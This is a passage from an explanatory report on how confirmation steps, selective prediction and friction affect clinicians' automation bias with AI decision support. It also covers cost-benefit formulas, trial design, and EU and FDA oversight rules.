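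In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians read cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), any combination of these, or none. The correct treatments were antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD.

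Every clinician first treated three patients without AI and then six with it. Three of those six had at least one prediction that was probably wrong. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the predictions. For the other 134, the software hid the doubtful ones and displayed a message that the model "defers to you".

The table covers only the conditions for which the AI's predictions were mostly wrong.

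| | No AI | All predictions shown | Doubtful predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Gave a treatment that the patient didn't need | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Left out a treatment that the patient needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding doubtful predictions recovered some of the accuracy that clinicians lost when they saw them. Unnecessary treatment fell almost to the level seen without AI. But clinicians left out needed treatments about as often as when they saw the wrong predictions, and significantly more often than without AI. Their diagnoses followed a similar pattern. Jabbour and colleagues note that in respiratory failure, leaving out a needed treatment may do more harm than giving an unnecessary one.

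The researchers offer two explanations but tested neither. Clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the patient didn't have the condition. Or the predictions that remained on the screen may have come to mind more easily, so that the clinician treated the heart failure the AI had mentioned and gave less thought to the pneumonia it had left out.

Clinicians had to show that they understood the message before they could continue. They also had to rate the likelihood of all three conditions for every patient, including any condition on which the AI had deferred. Neither requirement prevented the rise in missed treatments. Clinicians can enter a number for a condition without properly considering it, so a required field may not solve the problem.

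The order of the cases may also have contributed. Everyone worked without AI first, so fatigue could have worsened performance on later cases in both groups. But fatigue can't explain the difference between the two AI groups, because both saw the AI in the same part of the survey.

When the software hid doubtful predictions, clinicians who had used decision support before regained all nine percentage points of accuracy they had lost, while first-time users regained only three of 12. The experienced group left out needed treatments two points more often than without AI, compared with 13 points for the first-time users. These comparisons were exploratory, and the experienced users were also older and more likely to be physicians. But practice with the software might help clinicians understand what a missing prediction means.

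The researchers in this study knew the correct diagnoses and used them to choose which predictions to hide. They also hid a few correct predictions to imitate an imperfect system, but they never showed a wrong prediction by accident. A hospital's software would have to estimate which predictions were wrong without knowing the correct diagnoses, and would sometimes show a wrong prediction with no warning.

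### An extra click on selected topics

A non-clinical experiment took the opposite approach and made advice harder to reach when people probably didn't need it. *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (Collins, Chen and colleagues, 2024) asked 100 people online to answer multiple-choice questions on US foreign policy, mathematics, computer science and biology. Participants could click a button to see an early OpenAI model's answer. That model is long out of date, so the experiment is mainly useful for showing how people react.

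Participants first took a quiz with five questions on each topic. About half then faced an extra step whenever they asked for the model's answer on a topic where they had scored higher than the model. A message compared the model's usual score with theirs, and they had to click a second button to confirm that they really wanted to see the prediction.

People in this group looked at the model's answers significantly less often than people in the control group, but their accuracy was not significantly different. On foreign policy questions, for example, they got 46% right and the control group got 40%, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers did not record people's own answers before they saw the model's, so it is unclear from the experiment whether this group rejected wrong advice more often.

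The most useful finding for hospitals is that people in the friction group asked for the model's answers less often in biology, where the model was right about 90% of the time and nobody saw the extra click. Collins and colleagues suggest that people may have applied the warnings about other topics to biology, or become more confident in themselves. Participants' accuracy in biology didn't change, but the same reaction in a hospital could lead clinicians to ignore an AI system where it is most reliable.

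A short quiz is also a poor way to judge expertise. On mathematics, the model was right about 30% of the time, so two correct answers out of five were enough to beat it. Someone guessing at random among four options has a 37% chance of getting at least two right, and would then have received a message that they were better at mathematics than the model.

Hospitals would face the same problem if they used a handful of test cases to decide which clinicians need extra checks. Collins and colleagues also warn that selective friction could burden some groups more than others, because measured expertise may differ between groups. A junior doctor who gets many extra checks would have less time per patient than a senior colleague who gets few.

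### When nothing is flagged

A selective check could make clinicians less careful with unflagged advice. If the software usually warns them about doubtful advice, they may assume that advice without a warning is correct.

The best evidence comes from studies of software that marks signs of disease. The mammography readers studied by Taib and colleagues and the students in the prescribing experiment missed more when software failed to warn them than when they worked without it.

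*Artificial intelligence-supported lung cancer detection by multi-institutional readers with multi-vendor chest radiographs* (2021) describes a physician who correctly identified a cancer on a chest X-ray but changed the answer after the software failed to mark it. One case is not enough to estimate how often this happens, but it shows that a missing mark can overturn a correct judgement as well as discourage someone from searching.

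The 32 breast cancers that both the AI and the second reader missed are weak evidence of lower vigilance, because the radiologist might have missed them without AI too.

All of these findings concern missing marks on a patient's scan or order. A missing flag on AI advice is slightly different, because the clinician still sees the advice and can disagree with it. The effect probably carries over, since in both cases people treat the absence of a warning as information, but nobody has measured its size for flags on advice. In the biology result from Collins and colleagues, warnings in one area made people warier of the AI elsewhere, which suggests the opposite effect.

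Lower vigilance on unflagged advice doesn't necessarily cancel out the benefit of extra checks. In the invented example, clinicians catch 24 of the 40 flagged errors and four of the ten unflagged ones. If they stopped checking unflagged advice altogether, they would still catch 24 errors, compared with 20 without the extra checks.

The benefit is easier to lose with a weaker flag. If it marks only 25 of the 50 errors, clinicians catch 15 of those and must catch at least five of the other 25, or 20%, to do as well as with no check. In Taib's study, sensitivity to unmarked cancers fell by nearly half. A similar drop here would lower clinicians' detection rate on unflagged errors from 40% to about 22%, and the extra checks would then have almost no benefit.

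AI can also improve overall results even if it makes radiologists miss some abnormalities it leaves unmarked. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* compared screening with and without AI support in 463,094 women in Germany. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and called back a similar share of women for more tests. The radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The totals also can't show whether radiologists missed cancers they would have found unaided.

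Designers could make a missing flag less reassuring by leaving unflagged advice plain instead of marking it green. They could also require the extra check on a few randomly chosen unflagged recommendations, so that clinicians can't assume every unflagged recommendation is safe. But random checks alone would be a slow way to measure vigilance. In the invented example, only about one in 87 unflagged recommendations is wrong, so 200 random checks would include just two or three errors. A hospital that wanted a reliable measure would need to plant errors among the unflagged recommendations and count how many of those errors clinicians caught.

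## How to tell a protective step from a needless one

A hospital can plant errors and count how many its clinicians catch, but it still has to decide whether the extra errors caught with a confirmation step are worth the effort. The same ten-second step can be worthwhile with one AI system and a waste of time with another.

### Time per extra error caught

A simple formula gives the price of a step in clinician time:

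time per extra error caught = t ÷ (p × Δs)

Here t is the number of seconds the step adds to each recommendation, p is the share of recommendations that are wrong, and Δs is the rise in the detection rate.

Suppose a step takes 10 seconds and raises the detection rate from 40% to 60%, so that Δs is 0.2. If 5% of recommendations are wrong, 1,000 recommendations include 50 errors, and clinicians catch ten more of them with the step than without it. They spend 10,000 seconds on the step in total, or about 17 minutes for each extra error caught.

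| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Extra errors caught per 1,000 recommendations | Clinician time per extra error caught |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 8 minutes |
| 5% | 10 | 17 minutes |
| 1% | 2 | 83 minutes |
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 14 hours |

As the AI improves, the step takes more effort for each additional error it catches. The bottom rows of the table may underestimate this effort, because they keep Δs at 0.2, and a step could easily help less once clinicians have learned that the advice is almost always right.

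The forced delay in New York emergency departments can be used to check the formula. Wrong-patient orders fell by 0.6 per 1,000 orders, and, according to NEJM, each averted error took 1.5 hours of physician time. That is 5,400 seconds, so the formula implies a delay of 5,400 × 0.6 ÷ 1,000, or about 3.2 seconds per order.

Green and colleagues measured an average of 4.2 seconds per ordering session, which can contain several orders. The two figures would agree if the average session had about 1.3 orders, and rounding in the published error rates could also explain part of the gap. Anyone who uses the formula has to count seconds and errors over the same unit. Counting 4.2 seconds for every order would have given 1.9 hours per averted error.

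The average is the right figure for t, even though a few slow cases can raise it, because a median would leave most of the time spent on those cases out of the total. The standard deviation of the viewing time was 4.0 seconds, nearly as large as the 4.2-second average, so some physicians must have kept the box open for much longer.

Both t and Δs also change as clinicians get used to a step. According to *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department*, re-typing took clinicians who knew the system about a third less time, which would cut the time spent per extra error caught by about a third. In the New York departments, the reduction in errors shrank by about a sixth over two years. If the delay still took 3.2 seconds per order, the clinician time spent per averted error rose from 1.5 hours to about 1.8.

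Wears's (2015) editorial, *Just a few seconds of your time*, drew attention instead to the total number of interruptions, which its title puts at 130 million or more a year. At 4.2 seconds each, they would take about 150,000 hours. But a large total is not by itself an argument against a step, because at 1.5 hours per near miss, the same hours would prevent about 100,000 near misses.

### Harm, delay and false rejections

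Time per extra catch says nothing about how bad the errors are, or what else the step does to patients. A fuller calculation subtracts three costs from the benefit:

net benefit = harm avoided − harm from false rejections − harm from delayed care − time spent

To add these up, a hospital needs a common unit. One option is the number of hours of clinician time it would give up to prevent each kind of event. Hours are a crude measure of a patient's suffering, but setting these numbers at least requires the hospital to state its priorities.

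The next table uses 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and the same ten-second step, which catches ten more errors. All values are invented and are given in hours.

| Situation | Value of the extra catches | Time spent on the step | Cost of false rejections | Cost of delayed care | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 2.8 | 0 | 0 | +7.2 |
| The errors are minor | 1.7 | 2.8 | 0 | 0 | −1.1 |
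| Clinicians reject more good advice | 10 | 2.8 | 15.8 | 0 | −8.6 |
| Some patients wait for treatment | 10 | 2.8 | 0 | 10 | −2.8 |

In the starting case, the step would take one hour of the hospital's time for each error it prevents, so it is clearly worthwhile. Each of the other rows changes one thing, and that change alone is enough to make the step no longer worthwhile.

In the second row, the errors are minor, such as an unnecessary repeat of a blood test, and preventing one is worth only ten minutes. A step that catches dangerous errors can be worthwhile even when those errors are rare. If only 0.1% of recommendations are wrong, each extra catch takes 14 hours, but that is still a good use of time if the error is a tenfold overdose that the hospital would spend 100 hours to prevent.

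Real errors vary in the same way. In the emergency departments that Green and colleagues studied, 41% of the retracted orders were for diagnostic procedures, 21% were for medications and the rest were nursing and miscellaneous orders. If the delay prevented all kinds equally well, it took about seven physician hours to prevent one wrong-patient medication order. Most of those orders would have done little damage, since Rzewnicki and colleagues describe dangerous complications from wrong-patient orders as rare.

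In the third row, the step makes clinicians reject an extra 10% of the correct recommendations. That is 95 more false rejections, and each takes ten minutes to sort out. These rejections cost far more time than the step itself. This formula gives their number for each extra catch:

extra false rejections per extra catch = ((1 − p) × Δf) ÷ (p × Δs)

where Δf is the rise in the false rejection rate. With Δf at 0.1 and Δs at 0.2, there are 9.5 extra false rejections per extra catch when 5% of the advice is wrong, and about 500 when 0.1% is.

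In the last row, five of the 1,000 patients wait for treatment, and the hospital values each delay at two hours. A few seconds of typing would rarely delay treatment enough to matter. The danger comes from steps that depend on another person, like the warfarin alert that left four patients waiting for a drug or going without it. According to *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System*, US inspectors expect a pharmacist to review nearly every medication order in advance, but not when a patient is critically ill and waiting could cause harm. An effortful step on AI advice should have a similar exception.

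### The comparisons a trial needs

The formulas are only as good as the value of Δs, and for AI advice there are few trustworthy estimates. A useful trial would randomly assign clinicians to one of four groups:

- no step
- a single click to confirm
- a plain delay as long as the effortful step
- the effortful step itself

Each comparison rules out a different explanation for an improvement.

| Comparison | Explanation that it rules out if the effortful step does better |
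|---|---|
| Effortful step and no step | Clinicians would have caught the errors anyway |
| Effortful step and a click | Any interruption would have worked |
| Effortful step and a plain delay | The extra seconds did the work |

Adelman and colleagues' randomised trial of re-typing had all of these groups except the plain delay. If a plain delay worked as well as a written reason, a hospital could use the delay without asking clinicians to write anything.

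In New York, physicians kept the box open well beyond the forced wait. To make the delay equal, researchers should therefore match the total time clinicians spend, not the length of the forced wait, and adjust the delay if those who do the effortful step get faster with practice. Every group also has to see the same information. If only the effortful step displays the patient's kidney function, for example, that information could explain any benefit.

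It's better to randomise clinicians than individual recommendations, because a confirmation step on one recommendation can change how clinicians treat the next. The groups should have a similar mix of experience. In the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, participants with more experience and more belief in their own ability tended to depend less on the AI, so a group with more of these participants could catch more errors regardless of which confirmation step it used.

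The planted errors should be about as common as real ones, so that the trial can reproduce the loss of vigilance that AHRQ warns of when a system rarely makes mistakes. Some should be problems the software fails to mention, to test for omission errors.

The trial also has to run for weeks, with early and late results reported separately, to show whether clinicians get used to the step or find ways around it.

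The results should report the detection rate and the false rejection rate separately for each group, so that readers can tell whether clinicians judged the AI's advice better or just rejected more of it.

The records should also include workload. In the computer simulation by Cenacchi and colleagues, a confirmation step slowed decisions slightly, but a short time limit sped them up whether or not the step was present. This result follows from how the researchers built the simulation, but real clinicians probably also hurry through a step on a busy shift. On such a shift, a low value of t may mean that they have stopped checking.

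### How many errors the trial must include

A standard formula gives the number of error cases needed in each group to detect a rise from 40% to 60%:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ 0.2² ≈ 94

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real one. So each group needs about 95 error cases if the cases are independent.

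If the same clinician sees several errors, the results won't be independent, because a careful clinician tends to catch most of them and a careless one few. Researchers allow for this by multiplying the sample size, n, by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of errors per clinician and ρ is the correlation between results from the same clinician. With five errors per clinician and a guessed correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 1.8. Each group then needs about 170 error cases, or 35 clinicians, so four groups need 140 clinicians.

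A clinician has to review 100 recommendations to see five errors if 5% are wrong, and 500 if 1% are wrong. A clinician can do this over several weeks of ordinary work, but not in an afternoon.

The comparison with a plain delay needs the largest sample. Suppose the delay alone raises detection from 40% to 50% and the effortful step raises it to 60%. A trial would need about 385 independent error cases per group to detect the ten-point difference between them, four times as many as before. With the same multiplier, each group would need nearly 140 clinicians, so several hospitals would probably have to run the trial together.

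A hospital that can run only two study groups should compare the effortful step with whatever it would use otherwise. If it would otherwise use a click, comparing the step with no step at all won't show whether the step works better than a click.

Even a trial of the minimum size gives only a rough estimate of the time spent per extra error caught. With 95 independent error cases per group and an observed rise of 20 points, the 95% confidence interval for Δs runs from about 6 to 34 points. If the step takes ten seconds and 5% of the advice is wrong, each extra error caught could therefore require anywhere from 10 to 55 minutes of confirmation time.

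### Disliked steps and useless steps

Hospitals often judge new software by its usability, because usability is much easier to measure than how many errors users catch. The software's logs record task time. Users rate their workload, or how demanding the work felt, on standard scales. The best-known scale, the NASA Task Load Index, covers mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and users' own performance. Users also fill out satisfaction questionnaires about whether the system is easy to use and whether they would want to keep using it.

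Workarounds are harder to detect because staff may not report them. Signs in the logs include the same reason pasted into dozens of records, replies entered faster than anyone could have read the advice, and a rise in telephone orders after the launch. Observers on the ward can find workarounds that the software doesn't record.

These measures describe how much a step burdens the people who use it, but whether the step is useless depends only on whether it raises the detection rate. People in the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues found the forcing steps more complex, but they followed less of the wrong advice. The doctors in the Namur study reported no difference with the pop-up, so it can hardly have annoyed them, but nobody has shown that it helped them catch errors.

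Clinicians' confidence is no better a guide. Rosbach and colleagues found that people who felt more confident while using the AI tended to rely on it more. A step that makes clinicians feel safer could therefore get excellent ratings and still fail to catch errors.

Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, argue that designers should treat friction as a resource rather than a usability flaw. They think it is most valuable where the software does most of the analysis and the user is likely to disengage. They also suggest automating less, for instance by showing evidence for and against several diagnoses without recommending one. Their argument is theoretical and has no experiment behind it, and it would also be wrong to assume that a step works because it annoys users.

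Clinicians' dislike of a step still matters because it gives them a reason to work around it, which can lower the detection rate later. It helps to ask what they dislike. If it is the wait, a designer may be able to shorten it. If they complain that the question never fits the patient, the step may well be useless too.

### When to keep, change or remove a step

Before launching a step, a hospital should write down the smallest rise in detection that would make it worthwhile, the most time it would spend per extra error caught, and how many false rejections and delayed treatments it would accept. Otherwise it will be tempted to choose these limits after seeing the results. About three months after the launch, it can plant errors again and compare clinicians who have the step with a group who don't.

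| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| Detection has risen enough and the costs are within their limits | Keep the step |
| Detection has risen enough but a cost is too high | Shorten the step or restrict it to riskier recommendations, then test again |
| A click, a plain delay or a better display works about as well | Switch to the cheaper option |
| The data rule out a worthwhile rise in detection | Remove the step |
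| False rejections or delays do more harm than the extra catches prevent | Suspend the step immediately |
| There is too little data to tell | Continue testing until a fixed date, then remove the step unless it has proved itself |

Failing to find a benefit doesn't rule one out. Suppose the hospital wants a rise of at least five points. A confidence interval from −4 to +3 points rules that out, so the hospital should remove the step. An interval from −5 to +25 doesn't, and removing the step on that evidence could remove real protection. But a hospital can't test forever, and without a deadline it would keep adding steps that nobody has shown to work.

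The patient photographs that Salmasian and colleagues studied add no time (t = 0), so an effortful step against wrong-patient orders would have to prevent noticeably more errors than a photograph to justify the time it takes.

The hospital should repeat the calculation whenever the manufacturer updates the model. If it is willing to spend at most two hours per extra catch, a ten-second step with a Δs of 0.2 is worthwhile only while more than about 0.7% of the advice is wrong. If an update brings the error rate below that, the step will take more than two hours per extra catch, even though clinicians' behavior hasn't changed. Someone has to review a random sample of recommendations to estimate the error rate, and at a rate of 1%, a sample of 500 would contain only about five errors.

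Removing a step from a few randomly chosen wards first is safer than removing it from the whole hospital at once. This allows a fair comparison with the other wards and shows whether errors come back, as inappropriate antibiotic prescribing did after the prompts discouraging it stopped.

Some steps, such as the two-factor signature for controlled drugs in the US, have to stay for other reasons. The hospital should make these as quick as it can.

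### What the law asks for

Neither the main EU rule on human oversight nor the FDA's latest advice on independent review specifies an effortful step for clinical use.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's current text, requires oversight in proportion to a system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. The maker can build the necessary measures into the product or tell the hospital what to put in place.

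The article's one demanding confirmation step applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. There are exceptions, for example in law enforcement when this requirement is disproportionate under the law.

According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the act's high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, including medical devices. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the Annex III systems as stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment and access to essential services.

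Most clinical decision support in the EU falls under the later date. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, a medical device that uses AI is high-risk if EU law requires an outside body to assess it, and the vast majority of these devices need such an assessment.

These duties may change before they begin. The European Commission has proposed making the medical device rules the main framework and limiting how far the AI Act applies to devices. According to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, the European Parliament's health committee supports removing duplicate requirements but wants health institutions to have rules on human supervision of high-risk devices. The committee's position is a negotiating position and not yet law.

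In the US, the latest guidance from the FDA (2026), dated 29 January, replaced a version issued three weeks earlier. It describes the information that software should provide to meet the independent-review condition, which it must satisfy to avoid regulation as a medical device. The software or its labelling should state the intended use, the data it needs, how the developers built and tested the algorithm, and how well it performed. The output should identify anything missing or unexpected in the patient's data. Several of the guidance's examples describe a recommendation that a clinician should "review, revise and finalize", but the advice on independent review doesn't call for re-typing, a wait or a written reason. It says that some developers may need usability testing to show that clinicians can carry out the review.

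The guidance is not binding, and developers can meet the condition in other ways. It also leaves out a lot of clinical AI, because software that analyses medical images or supports urgent decisions remains a device.

Because the EU's rule doesn't prescribe a particular step, inspectors will have to decide what counts as effective oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper, describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. Inspectors could use a checklist to confirm that a confirmation box exists and that clinicians can override the AI, but they would need an experiment with known errors to measure how many of those errors clinicians catch.
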